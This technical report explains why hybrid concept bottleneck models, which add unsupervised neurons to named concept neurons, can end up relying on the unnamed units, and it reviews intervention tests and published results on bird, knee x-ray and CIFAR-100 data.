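# When the final layer of a concept bottleneck model relies on its unsupervised neurons

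## Concept bottlenecks and the unsupervised neurons added to them

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that first estimates how strongly each of a list of named, human-understandable concepts is present in the input, then computes its output from those estimates. This design is meant to let people read the reasons behind a prediction and correct them by hand. Because a list of named concepts rarely covers everything a task needs, many versions also include unsupervised neurons, which have no assigned meaning. These neurons often raise accuracy, but the model can end up relying mainly on them, so that the named concepts have little effect on the output even though their estimates remain accurate.

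### How the bottleneck works

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave the design its present name and wrote it as $f(g(x))$. The function $g$ turns an input $x$, such as a photograph, into $k$ numbers, one for each concept, and $f$ turns those numbers into the prediction. Each of the $k$ units in the middle is a concept neuron. Training pushes its value, the concept activation, toward the label that annotators gave for that concept. The function $f$ is the final layer. Koh and colleagues tried the design on identifying a bird's species (out of 200) from 112 attributes, such as wing color and beak shape, and on grading arthritis in knee x-rays from ten clinical findings, such as bone spurs. The final layer was a single linear layer for the birds and a small three-layer network for the knees.

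*What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 papers on these models, illustrates the design with a picture of a living room. The model gives "indoor" an activation of 0.8, "brightness" 0.6 and "bed" 0.8. The room has no bed, and the mistaken activation for "bed" makes the model output "bedroom". To see how, suppose with made-up weights that the final layer scores "living room" as indoor + brightness, and "bedroom" as indoor + 2 × bed. "Living room" then scores 1.4 and "bedroom" 2.4. A user can see from the sum that "bed" contributed 1.6 of the 2.4. If she sets that activation to 0, the score for "bedroom" drops to 0.8 and the output changes to "living room", with no retraining.

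Setting a concept activation by hand and recomputing the output is called an intervention. Koh and colleagues note that an intervention changes a value inside the model and does not show what would happen if the real thing changed. A swollen knee may be good evidence of arthritis without causing it, and correcting the model's estimate of the swelling can still improve the diagnosis.

The design carries an assumption about the data. For anyone who already has the concept values, the rest of the input must tell nothing more about the label:

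$$p(y \mid x, c) = p(y \mid c)$$

where $y$ is the label and $c$ the vector of concept values. Statisticians write the same condition as $y \perp x \mid c$. A concept set that meets it is complete. The wiring of the model sends every prediction through $c$ whether or not the condition holds. When it fails, either the model loses accuracy or the missing information gets into the concept activations in some unintended way.

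Whether a set of concepts is complete depends on the task. In the user study *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), six concepts such as "yellow nape" and "striped breast" distinguish Le Conte's sparrow from the Savannah sparrow. Six yes-or-no concepts have only 64 combinations, so the same six could not separate 200 species.

The way the concepts are labeled matters too. Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same attributes by majority vote. If most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labeled as having them, even one whose wings are out of sight. In *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) found that the final layer predicts the right species 99% of the time from these labels, but only 37% of the time from the original labels, which annotators gave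 photograph by photograph. Both sets of labels covered the same attributes, but the photograph-level labels were much noisier.

### What an incomplete concept set costs

The same paper contains the clearest example of an incomplete concept set. CIFAR-100 is a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, grouped into 20 superclasses of five. The aquatic mammals superclass, for instance, contains beavers, dolphins, otters, seals and whales. Zabounidis and colleagues used the superclasses as the concepts and predicting the class as the task.

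Even if the concept layer never errs, five equally likely classes remain when it outputs "aquatic mammal", so the final layer's accuracy cannot exceed 20%. Blind guessing would achieve 1%, so the concepts are useful but not sufficient. Identifying one class out of 100 takes about 6.6 bits of information. The superclass supplies 4.3 of them, and no choice of weights in the final layer can recover the other 2.3.

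In the experiment, the bottleneck model reached 20% accuracy with the true superclasses as input, which matched the arithmetic. It reached 11% with its own predicted superclasses, which contain errors. Accuracy rose to 60% when Zabounidis and colleagues added unlabeled units alongside the concepts.

Designers can also respond to an incomplete set of concepts by adding more named concepts or using a more powerful final layer, but Knab and colleagues note that both make the model harder to read. They add that the complete set of relevant concepts is rarely known in advance. This makes adding a few unsupervised neurons attractive, since nobody has to work out which concepts are missing.

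### The hybrid model

A concept bottleneck model with unsupervised neurons added is a hybrid model. With a linear final layer it computes

$$\text{output} = W_c\,c + W_u\,u + b$$

The output is one score per class, and the model predicts the class with the highest score. The vector $c$ holds the $k$ concept activations, as before, and the vector $u$ holds the values of the $m$ unsupervised neurons, which the network also computes from the input. $W_c$ is a table of weights with one row per class and one column per concept, and each entry gives how much one concept adds to the score of one class. $W_u$ holds the corresponding weights for the unsupervised neurons, and $b$ is a constant for each class. With $m = 0$, the formula describes an ordinary concept bottleneck model. When the final layer is a small network instead, the output can't be separated into a sum like this and can only be written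 as $f(c, u)$.

Concept labels give each entry of $c$ a meaning during training. The neurons in $u$ learn only from the task loss, the penalty for wrong outputs, so they come to encode whatever lowers it. In CIFAR-100, $c$ would ideally encode the superclass and $u$ would encode which of its five classes the image belongs to, but nothing in the formula enforces this division.

If the model in the living room example also has an unsupervised neuron with a value of 1 and a weight of 2 toward "bedroom", the bedroom's score rises to 4.4. The user notices that the model has wrongly detected a bed and sets that concept to 0, which lowers the score by 1.6, as before. This leaves the bedroom at 2.8 and the living room at 1.4, so the output does not change. The user has corrected the only visible mistake, and nothing in the concept list explains why the model still answers "bedroom".

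Koh and colleagues had already touched on this in 2020. They remarked that in older models that predict the label from both the concepts and the raw input, a user cannot intervene on one concept in isolation because of the "side channel" from input to label.

### Other forms of the extra units

Researchers have built the second route in several ways. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, fit them all into one scheme. A model of this family has one part that predicts concepts from the input, another that predicts some further quantity $u$ from the input, and a last part that combines them:

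$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c,u} p(c \mid x)\; p(u \mid x)\; p(y \mid c, u)$$

The variants differ in what $u$ is and in how the last part uses it.

The simplest design places unsupervised neurons alongside the concept neurons. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues added one unlabeled neuron to two concept neurons. Sawada and Nakamura's 2022 model also has extra neurons, and it computes a weight for each concept and each extra neuron from each input. Debot and Marra count both the extra neurons and these input-dependent weights as part of the side channel.

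Yuksekgonul and colleagues, also in 2022, used a correction term. A readable predictor, such as a linear layer, computes a score from the concepts alone, and a second predictor adds a correction to that score. Because the correction is only added, anyone can leave it out and see how well the concepts predict on their own.

The concept embedding models of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, from the same year, give each concept a vector instead of a single number. For concept $i$, the network computes two vectors from the input, $u_{i,1}$ for when the concept is present and $u_{i,2}$ for when it is absent, and mixes them as $c_i u_{i,1} + (1 - c_i) u_{i,2}$. A neural network then computes the output from the mixed vectors. These concept vectors also contain the unnamed information, so the design has no separate block of extra neurons.

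The model that Debot and colleagues introduced in 2024 departs furthest from the formula. It learns a set of logic rules over the concepts, and for each input a selector picks the one rule that the model applies. A person can read every rule but can't see why the selector chose it. If two rules give opposite answers for the same concepts, the selector's choice determines the output.

### Reliance, overlap and leakage

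Three different faults can occur in these models, and the literature often runs them together.

Reliance is how far the output depends on the unsupervised neurons rather than on the concepts. Debot and Marra describe an extreme case, a model with a single unsupervised neuron that encodes the class label itself. The final layer can copy the answer from that neuron and use none of the concepts. The layer is linear, so anyone can read its weights, but they show only that the answer came from a neuron with no assigned meaning.

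Overlap occurs when the unsupervised neurons store information that the concept neurons already hold. Mahinpei and colleagues found it in a small artificial dataset with three independent yes-or-no concepts, where the task was to say whether at least two were true. They provided labels for two of the concepts and left one unsupervised neuron for the third. Over repeated runs, that neuron did not consistently learn the third concept, and it sometimes carried information about the two labeled ones.

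Leakage occurs when a concept neuron's activation carries information beyond the concept's meaning, and it can happen without any unsupervised neurons. Mahinpei and colleagues showed this with handwritten digits. They trained a network to predict two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two predictions. The data contained no fours or fives, so both concepts were false for every image and the second network should have scored 50%, but it scored 69%. The predictions were probabilities, and the exact size of a small probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary of "looks like a 4", which reveals something about the image's shape.

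Leakage can hide the limit that an incomplete set of concepts places on a model's performance. On the artificial dataset, Mahinpei and colleagues also trained a model with neurons for two of the three concepts and no unsupervised neurons. A model using only the true values of those two concepts can achieve an area under the ROC curve of at most 0.875, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The trained model reached 0.999 because it had learned to encode information about the third concept in the activations of the other two.

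Any of these faults can appear without the others. If the neurons in $u$ duplicate every concept but the weights in $W_u$ are zero, the overlap is complete but the final layer does not rely on $u$. An ideal CIFAR-100 hybrid would have no overlap, because $u$ would only distinguish the five classes within a superclass, but it would rely heavily on $u$, with good reason. So a method that removes overlap does not necessarily reduce reliance.

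The field uses "leakage" for two different problems, which makes the literature hard to follow. Zabounidis and colleagues use "concept-residual leakage" for what this report calls overlap, and they present the extra neurons as its source. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) lists a side channel among the remedies for leakage. Both views are reasonable, because extra neurons can hold missing information that might otherwise enter the concept activations, but they can also duplicate concept information.

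### Why the fault is easy to miss

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) built a text-generating hybrid in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*. They write that the final layer may "over-rely on the unsupervised layer", which can make the concept activations irrelevant to the predictions.

Good scores do not rule this out. In an ordinary concept bottleneck model, high concept accuracy is a fair sign that interventions will work, because the output depends only on the concepts. This doesn't hold in a hybrid model, where the concept labels train the concept neurons to be right whether or not the final layer uses them. If $W_c$ shrinks to zero, the network predicts concepts and labels side by side from the same input, with no link between them. Koh and colleagues trained such a network for comparison. It classified bird species with a 16.2% error rate, the lowest of all their models and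 better than the 19.9% of their best bottleneck, but changing its concepts had no effect on the species it predicted.

Researchers have seldom looked for this fault systematically. Knab and colleagues counted 50 papers on concept bottleneck models from 2025, up from two in 2020, and more than 80% of the works in their survey deal only with images. They report that most evaluations cover task accuracy, concept accuracy or the response to interventions, but rarely how these relate to one another. The field has no standard protocol for checking whether a model uses its concepts as intended. New hybrids still appear. For example, *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (October 2026) includes versions of its datasets with deliberately incomplete sets of concepts.

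## How training shifts the prediction to the unsupervised neurons

Training a hybrid model minimizes a task loss and a concept loss, which compares each concept activation with its label. Zabounidis and colleagues write the total as the task loss plus $\lambda$ times the concept loss, so a larger $\lambda$ gives the concepts more weight. Neither loss depends on how much the final layer relies on the concept neurons versus the unsupervised neurons, and several features of ordinary training shift that reliance toward the unsupervised neurons.

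### Every split of the weight gives the same loss

As an illustration, suppose that one unsupervised neuron has learned to repeat one concept exactly, so that $u = c$. The score for a class is then

$$w_c\,c + w_u\,u = (w_c + w_u)\,c$$

and only the sum of the two weights matters. Weights of 4 and 0, 2 and 2, or 0 and 4 give the same predictions and the same task loss on every input. They differ only when someone intervenes. If a user changes $c$ from 1 to 0, the unsupervised neuron stays at 1, so the score drops by 4 in the first case, by 2 in the second and not at all in the third.

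Debot and Marra give an example of two models that differ in this way. They trained linear hybrids on CelebA, a collection of 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces labeled with attributes such as "blond hair", to predict, among other tasks, whether the person is young. The most accurate model trained in the ordinary way reached 84.94% accuracy, and many of its largest weights belonged to unsupervised neurons. A second model, trained with an added penalty for relying on those neurons, reached 84.75%, and its large weights belonged to concepts such as "gray hair". Accuracy differed by only about 0.2 points, so the task loss did very little to steer training toward the second model rather than the first.

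### How gradient descent divides the weight

Since the loss leaves the split open, the path that training takes decides it, and that path is not even-handed. Take one concept $c$ and one unsupervised neuron that carries the same signal at a different scale, $u = s\,c$ with $s > 0$. The score is $z = w_c\,c + w_u\,s\,c$, and the chain rule gives the two gradients:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_c} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\,c \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_u} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\,s\,c$$

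The second gradient is always $s$ times the first. If both weights start at zero, $w_u = s\,w_c$ therefore holds after every step, whatever the loss function, the data or the learning rate. The concept contributes $w_c\,c$ to the score and the unsupervised neuron contributes $w_u\,u = s^2 w_c\,c$, so the neuron's share is

$$\frac{s^2}{1 + s^2}$$

The unsupervised neuron's contribution to the score is proportional to $s^2$ because its weight grows $s$ times as fast and multiplies a value $s$ times as large. Its share of the score is 50% at $s = 1$, 80% at $s = 2$ and 90% at $s = 3$. Adding more unsupervised neurons has a similar effect. If $m$ of them each copy the concept at the concept's own scale, all the weights grow equally and the copies contribute $m/(m+1)$ of the score, which is 90% for nine copies and 98% for 64.

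The scale of $u$ can also grow during training. Labels keep concept activations between 0 and 1, but they don't constrain $u$, and the task loss trains the layers that compute it. Suppose that the scale $s$ starts at 1 and trains with the same small learning rate as the weights. Then $s$ and $w_u$ speed up each other's growth, which gives $s = \cosh w_c$ and $w_u = \sinh w_c$. The unsupervised neuron's share is 64% when $w_c$ reaches 1 and 77% when it reaches 1.5, whereas it would have stayed at 50% with a fixed scale.

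The exact figures depend on the optimizer. Debot and Marra used AdamW, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. The neuron's weight therefore no longer grows faster, but the neuron's value is still larger, so its share becomes $s/(1+s)$, or 75% at $s = 3$. The result for $m$ equal copies does not change.

A more serious limit is that the derivation requires $u$ to be an exact copy of $c$. When the two differ even slightly, there is usually one best pair of weights, and a linear layer that trains for long enough approaches it regardless of scale. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, tested this with artificial data containing two features. One indicated the correct class 90% of the time, while the other was less reliable but had a larger amplitude. Linear models relied on the larger feature about as much as the statistically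 best classifier would. A single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to create a bias toward it, and adding depth increased the bias. A standard image network showed the same bias on images of a circle and a square whose colors both indicated the class. It relied more on the color of the bigger shape even when that color was the less reliable guide.

A hybrid model can contain both situations. If its final layer is linear, scale matters mainly for near-copies and for training that stops early. But the layers that compute $u$ are nonlinear, and in many designs the final layer is too.

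### Penalties on the weights

Designers often add a penalty on large weights so that each output depends on only a few concepts, which makes explanations shorter. If the penalty covers only the concept weights, it unintentionally favors the unsupervised neurons. Suppose again that $u = c$, with a penalty of $\lambda\,|w_c|$ and none on $w_u$. Moving one unit of weight from $w_c$ to $w_u$ leaves every prediction unchanged and lowers the penalty by $\lambda$. The total loss is therefore lowest at $w_c = 0$ for any $\lambda > 0$. A smaller penalty only slows the shift, because the task loss pushes both weights equally while the penalty pulls only $w_c$ toward zero.

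When the penalty covers only the concept weights and the unsupervised neurons copy a concept imperfectly, the concept's weight shrinks until shrinking it further would raise the prediction error more than it lowers the penalty. The text-generating model of Sun and colleagues, for example, applies its penalty only to the weights from concept neurons to output tokens.

Penalizing both sets of weights equally does not solve the problem either. If $u = s\,c$ and the penalty is on the squares of both weights, the smallest penalty for a given score occurs at $w_u = s\,w_c$, the same uneven split that gradient descent produces without a penalty. If the penalty is on absolute values, producing one unit of score adds $\lambda$ to the penalty through the concept and $\lambda/s$ through the unsupervised neuron, so all the weight goes on $u$ whenever $s$ is greater than 1.

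### Coarse concepts beside a wide, task-trained layer

So far $u$ has only repeated information that a concept already provides. Often $u$ is more informative about the label than the concept is, which gives the final layer a statistical reason to use it.

Concept activations are often rounded before they reach the final layer. Debot and Marra set each one to 0 or 1 at a threshold of 50%, so the final layer receives the same value for predictions of 0.51 and 0.99. They did this to prevent leakage, which *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) attributes in part to final layers that receive probabilities. Rounding removes that source of leakage, but the unsupervised neurons can still carry the lost detail. Debot and Marra's models had up to 256 of these neurons, and their values were not rounded.

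*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) measures the loss on the bird photographs from the original work on concept bottlenecks. It uses linear classifiers trained to predict the species from different parts of a model. Rounding the concept scores lowered accuracy by 0.58 points when all birds of a species shared the same concept labels, and by 5.11 points with noisier labels that varied from photograph to photograph. In a concept embedding model, a classifier that read the concept vectors beat one that read the concept scores by 5.30 points with the shared labels and 16.34 points with the noisier ones. In both cases, the unnamed part of the model held more information about the species than the scores did.

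A modest advantage in accuracy can be enough to make a concept irrelevant. To illustrate, let the answer be yes or no with equal frequency. Concept $c$ agrees with it on 80% of inputs, $u$ agrees on 90%, and their errors are independent. Code both as +1 or −1. The best weight for each signal is the logarithm of its odds of being right:

$$w_c = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} \approx 1.39 \qquad\qquad w_u = \ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} \approx 2.20$$

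Whenever the two disagree, $u$ outweighs $c$, so the prediction follows $u$ on every input. The concept has 39% of the total weight but never changes an answer, only the model's confidence in it. In real models, many concepts can together outweigh $u$, so the prediction rarely follows $u$ on every input, but the example shows that a concept can have a sizable weight without changing any answers.

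The unsupervised neurons are also likely to become accurate quickly, because the task loss trains them directly to predict the label. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a network picked up and used a shortcut signal more easily as the signal's correlation with the true label rose.

### When a linear final layer cannot compute the answer

Even when the concepts completely determine the answer, a linear layer may be unable to compute it from them. Debot and Marra show this with exclusive or (XOR), where the answer is yes if exactly one of two concepts is true.

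To see why, call the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and the constant $b$, and let a positive score mean yes and a negative score mean no. The layer needs $w_1 + b > 0$ and $w_2 + b > 0$ for the two yes cases, and adding these gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2b > 0$. It needs $b < 0$ and $w_1 + w_2 + b < 0$ for the two no cases, and adding these gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2b < 0$. These two results contradict each other, so the layer gets at least one of the four cases wrong.

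Two unsupervised neurons remove the difficulty. One encodes "$c_1$ and not $c_2$" and the other encodes "$c_2$ and not $c_1$":

| $c_1$ | $c_2$ | Correct answer | $u_1$: $c_1$ and not $c_2$ | $u_2$: $c_2$ and not $c_1$ | $u_1 + u_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | yes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A final layer that computes $u_1 + u_2 - 0.5$ is always correct and gives both concepts a weight of zero. Its output depends entirely on the unsupervised neurons, even though they contain no information that the concepts lack.

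A different solution does use the concepts. It needs only one unsupervised neuron, $u$, which encodes "$c_1$ and $c_2$", if the final layer computes $c_1 + c_2 - 2u - 0.5$. Interventions still fail, however. Suppose the model detects both concepts and answers no, and a user corrects $c_1$ to 0. The right answer is now yes, but $u$ stays at 1, so the score falls from −0.5 to −1.5 and the model still answers no. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* identifies this as a general weakness of hybrids, since an intervention often leaves the unsupervised values unchanged.

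The same pattern appears in MNIST-Addition, a task Debot and Marra used in which a model predicts the sum of two handwritten digits. The concepts identify the digits, so they are complete. These models have a separate yes-or-no output for each possible sum. For the output "the sum is 9", the pairs (0, 9) and (9, 0) should give yes while (0, 0) and (9, 9) should give no, which is XOR again. Debot and Marra's linear hybrids were accurate only when they depended wholly on the unsupervised neurons, and the hybrids that were independent of those neurons were very inaccurate.

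A small network as the final layer can compute XOR from the concepts alone, but it is harder to read. Debot and Marra conclude that, for the same accuracy on a task like this, a model with a readable final layer has to rely more on its unsupervised neurons than one with an opaque final layer. A more powerful final layer does not remove this reliance, though. On the same digit task, they also found it in models with sufficient concepts and a network as the final layer, as expected when every split has the same loss.

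### Joint, sequential and independent training

Koh and colleagues described three ways to train an ordinary concept bottleneck model. Independent training fits the concept neurons to the concept labels and separately trains the final layer on the true concept values. Sequential training fits the concept neurons first and then trains the final layer on their predictions. Joint training trains both at once, so the task loss also changes the concept neurons.

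Unsupervised neurons complicate this. The task loss reaches them only through the final layer, so the two have to train together. Zabounidis and colleagues therefore call sequential training impractical for hybrids and use what they call semi-independent training. The final layer receives the true concepts, and the task loss reaches the unsupervised neurons but not the concept neurons. Other work makes different choices:

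| Training method | Concept values given to the final layer | Task loss changes the concept neurons? |
|---|---|---|
| Joint: Sun and colleagues, for text generation | Predicted | Yes |
| Close to sequential: Debot and Marra | Predicted, then rounded to 0 or 1 | No |
| Semi-independent: Zabounidis and colleagues | True | No |

Under joint training, information missing from the concepts can reach the output through the unsupervised neurons $u$ or by leaking into the concept activations, which the task loss can also reshape. Joint training could thus lower reliance on $u$ while increasing leakage. Blocking the task loss at the concept neurons protects their meaning, but the missing information can then reach the output only through $u$.

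Whether the final layer is trained on true or predicted concepts also affects which signal the output follows. In the earlier example with two signals, the predicted concept was right 80% of the time and $u$ was right 90% of the time, so the output followed $u$. Suppose the final layer is instead trained on the true concept, which agrees with the answer on 95% of inputs. The concept's best weight rises to 2.94, above the 2.20 for $u$, so the output follows the concept. When the model is in use, it has only predicted concepts but still follows them, so its accuracy is 80%, although following $u$ would have given 90%.

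Training the final layer on true concepts therefore tends to reduce its reliance on $u$ and make the model more vulnerable to its own concept errors. Debot and Marra trained it on predicted concepts so that it would adjust to such errors. In a hybrid model, this means giving more weight to $u$. No published comparison appears to have isolated how the choice between true and predicted concepts affects reliance, so the size of the effect in real models is unknown.

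### Evidence from networks with two informative inputs

Networks that combine different kinds of input, such as video and sound, have a closely related problem that researchers have studied for years. These networks often underuse one input even though it would be useful.

Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, proposed that a network with two inputs comes to rely on the one it can learn from faster and then stops learning from the other. Their networks had one branch per input, with connections between the branches. To measure how much each branch used the other's input, they replaced the information arriving from the other branch with its average over the training data and recorded the relative drop in accuracy. In a network that recognized hand gestures from color video and depth images, accuracy fell by 63% in the color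 branch and 1% in the depth branch.

Wu and colleagues also gave networks two identical copies of one input. Many networks still relied mostly on one copy, and the favored copy varied from run to run. In the linear derivation above, two identical signals that start with equal weights contribute equally to the prediction, so deep networks evidently amplify small random differences in initialization. When the two inputs differed, the networks consistently favored the same one. The imbalance also grew when Wu and colleagues strengthened a penalty on the absolute size of all the weights, as expected from the calculation for such penalties.

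Neglecting one input did not always hurt accuracy. On a task with front and rear views of 3D objects, the network given both views scored 90.1%, slightly above the 89.3% of the best network given one view. The harm was obvious only when the favored input became unreliable. In one experiment, each digit appeared in both a colored image and a gray one. The color matched the digit during training but rarely afterward. A network given both images scored 45%, while one given only the gray image scored 99%.

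Gradient starvation is one explanation for this behavior. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term for cases in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. This happens because the gradient of cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, is proportional on each example to the probability that the model gives to wrong answers. In a yes-or-no task, this probability starts at 0.5. If the unsupervised neurons alone bring the score for the correct answer to 4, it falls to 0.018, and the concept weights learn about 28 times more slowly than at the start. The concept weights may stay small simply because the unsupervised neurons already classify the examples correctly.

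Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, proved a version of this. When two features interact in training and one is stronger, strengthening the stronger one lowers the trained network's response to the weaker one. The proof covers very wide networks that behave almost linearly, with two classes and two features. They also trained networks to sort handwritten digits into low and high, with a color that predicted the label better than the shape did. In the test data, the color usually indicated the wrong label, and accuracy fell to 23.7%. They then penalized the size of the network's outputs so that it could not become too confident from color alone. With this penalty, the network learned the shapes as well as the color, and accuracy rose to 68.4%, compared with a maximum of 75% from shape alone.

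Some of this work uses an architecture very similar to a hybrid model's final layer. *Improving Multi-Modal Learning with Uni-Modal Teachers* (2021) analyzes a linear layer over two concatenated sets of features, whose output is a sum of two predictors, as in $W_c\,c + W_u\,u$. The stronger set can fit nearly all the training data while the weaker one remains undertrained. In the paper's experiments, video encoders from such networks could not exceed 40% training accuracy on their own. *Modality Competition* (2022) explains theoretically why a jointly trained network of this kind can do worse than the best network with a single input. *Understanding and Overcoming Cross-modal Fusion Bias in Multimodal Anomaly Detection* (2026) examined three recent systems that detect anomalies from color and depth images, and in all three one input suppressed the other even though the suppressed input worked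 well alone.

These results apply only in part to hybrid models. None of the experiments used a concept bottleneck. In most of them, neglect leaves part of the network undertrained, whereas in a hybrid model the weights that connect the concepts to the output can end up undertrained. The unsupervised neurons also receive the same input as the concept neurons, often through the same earlier layers, so they can learn anything the concept neurons can. This makes duplication easier than it is between, say, video and sound.

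The direction of the effect is less certain, because greedy learning favors whatever becomes useful first, and that may not be $u$. In semi-independent training, the final layer receives perfect concepts from the first step while the unsupervised neurons start out untrained, so it could come to rely on the concepts if they are informative enough. It is more likely to rely on $u$ when $u$ draws on a pretrained network whose features already separate the classes and the concept neurons still have to learn. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) suggests that this early phase determines how a deep network combines its sources. It also warns that conclusions from wide, shallow networks do not transfer to the deep ones used in practice, which is a reason for caution about both the starvation theorem and the two-weight derivation.

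## Testing by intervention whether the concepts still affect the output

Since good accuracy scores cannot show whether a hybrid model uses its concepts, a more direct test is to change the concepts by hand and see what happens to the output. Suppose a hybrid estimates the probability $p$ of arthritis from one concept, "bone spurs", and one unsupervised neuron:

$$\text{logit} = 0.3\,c + 2.7\,u - 1.5 \qquad\qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\text{logit}}}$$

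For one x-ray both values are 1, so the logit is 1.5 and the probability is 0.82. A doctor looks at the x-ray, finds no bone spurs and sets $c$ to 0. The probability falls only to 0.77, and the model still predicts arthritis. A concept-only model with the logit $3c - 1.5$ also starts at 0.82, but the same correction lowers its probability to 0.18 and reverses the prediction.

| $c$ | $u$ | Hybrid | Concept-only model |
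|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

If $u$ copies $c$ exactly, unedited x-rays produce only the top and bottom rows. The two models agree on those rows, so telling the models apart requires an edit.

The hybrid's display gives a false reason for its output. A doctor who sees "bone spurs: present" beside "arthritis: 82%" will assume that the spurs led to the diagnosis and that the model would have answered differently without them. This is untrue of the hybrid, even when the knee does have bone spurs. A doctor who agrees with the listed concepts may therefore trust the diagnosis more because of evidence that hardly affected it. The display also omits whatever $u$ responded to, which could be a mark that one hospital prints on its films.

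### Three tests

Zabounidis and colleagues proposed three such tests. Each changes one part of the final layer's input and measures accuracy over a whole test set. The first replaces the predicted concepts with the true ones. The second replaces the predicted concepts with those predicted for a different, randomly chosen input. The third replaces the values of the unsupervised neurons with arbitrary ones, such as those from a different input.

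How to interpret the results depends on the concept set. Zabounidis and colleagues call an incomplete set useful if an ordinary bottleneck trained on it clearly beats chance, and useless if it does not. The table shows what their reasoning implies for a hybrid with no overlap that uses its concepts whenever they help:

| Test | Complete concepts | Incomplete but useful concepts | Useless concepts |
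|---|---|---|---|
| Insert true concepts | Matches an ordinary bottleneck given true concepts | Beats an ordinary bottleneck given true concepts | Little change |
| Swap in another input's concepts | Falls to near chance | Falls, possibly to near chance | Little change |
| Swap in other unsupervised values | Little change | Falls | Falls to near chance |

When the concepts are useful but incomplete, how far accuracy falls depends on what the unsupervised neurons encode. CIFAR-100 has 20 superclasses of five classes each. In the ideal hybrid, the concepts give the superclass and $u$ gives only the position within it. Swapping in another image's concepts should then cut accuracy to roughly 5%, because the other image's superclass is right one time in 20. Swapping $u$ instead should cut it to roughly 20%, because the other image's position is right one time in five.

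### Results on birds, knees and CIFAR-100

Zabounidis and colleagues ran the tests on CIFAR-100, on the bird photographs (a collection known as CUB) and on 36,369 knee x-ray data points from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI). They tested the birds twice, once with the shared species-level concept labels and once with the noisier photograph-level labels. The figures are accuracies in percent, averaged over three training runs, for an ordinary bottleneck and an ordinary hybrid:

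| Data | Model | Unedited | True concepts | Swapped concepts | Swapped unsupervised values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, species labels | Bottleneck | 75 | 99 | 2 | n/a |
| | Hybrid | 79 | 93 | 75 | 4 |
| OAI | Bottleneck | 69 | 96 | 39 | n/a |
| | Hybrid | 72 | 78 | 67 | 46 |
| CIFAR-100 | Bottleneck | 11 | 20 | 1 | n/a |
| | Hybrid | 60 | 72 | 59 | 2 |
| CUB, photograph labels | Bottleneck | 47 | 37 | 2 | n/a |
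| | Hybrid | 76 | 77 | 74 | 2 |

The species-level bird concepts are complete, so a hybrid does not need its unsupervised neurons. Yet giving it the concepts of another bird chosen at random lowered its accuracy by only four points, while changing the unsupervised values lowered it by 75. When the replacement values come from another photograph, both swaps leave the concepts describing one bird and the unsupervised neurons describing another. The output then matches the bird in the unsupervised neurons about 75% of the time and the bird in the concepts about 4%.

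On the knees, the hybrid's disadvantage is clearest when the concepts are corrected. If a doctor supplied all ten clinical findings correctly, the ordinary bottleneck would grade 96% of the knees correctly and the hybrid only 78%. Without corrections, the hybrid is three points more accurate. With swapped concepts, the hybrid grades 67% correctly, far above the bottleneck's 39%. That 39% is a reasonable estimate of what a model can achieve without information about the particular knee.

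The CIFAR-100 hybrid behaves very differently from the ideal one. Swapping its concepts left accuracy at 59% instead of about 5%, and swapping its unsupervised values left it at 2% instead of about 20%. Even allowing for errors in the predicted superclasses, which limit the ordinary bottleneck to 11%, the hybrid gets very little accuracy from its concepts alone. The unsupervised neurons evidently encode the whole class, including the superclass that the concepts already provide.

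The photograph-level bird labels are harder to interpret. The ordinary bottleneck reached 47% with these concepts on a task with 200 species, where chance is 0.5%, so they don't fit the paper's own definition of useless, although Zabounidis and colleagues treat them as an example of it and suggest that the hybrid learned to ignore them. The hybrid ignored concepts that contained a good deal of information, so the results look more like a severe case of reliance on the unsupervised neurons than a harmless one.

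### Why inserting true concepts is not enough

Researchers usually report only what happens when they insert true concepts, but Zabounidis and colleagues conclude that a rise in accuracy after corrections is not enough to establish that a model has little overlap. True concepts raise the bird hybrid's accuracy from 79% to 93%, which suggests that corrections work, but swapped concepts reveal the problem. Two of their modified hybrids both reached 96% with true bird concepts, but with swapped concepts one kept 60% and the other 19%.

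True concepts can help a model a lot even when random ones barely harm it, as an example with made-up scores shows. Suppose that for a photograph of a seal, the unsupervised neurons give "shark" a score of 3.4, "seal" 3.0 and every other class less than 1. Each superclass concept adds 1 to the scores of its five classes. The true superclass, aquatic mammals, raises "seal" to 4.0 and corrects the answer. A random superclass such as furniture raises "chair" and four other classes, but their scores stay below 2, so the answer is still "shark". A small concept weight can therefore fix many near misses while the unsupervised neurons still determine most answers.

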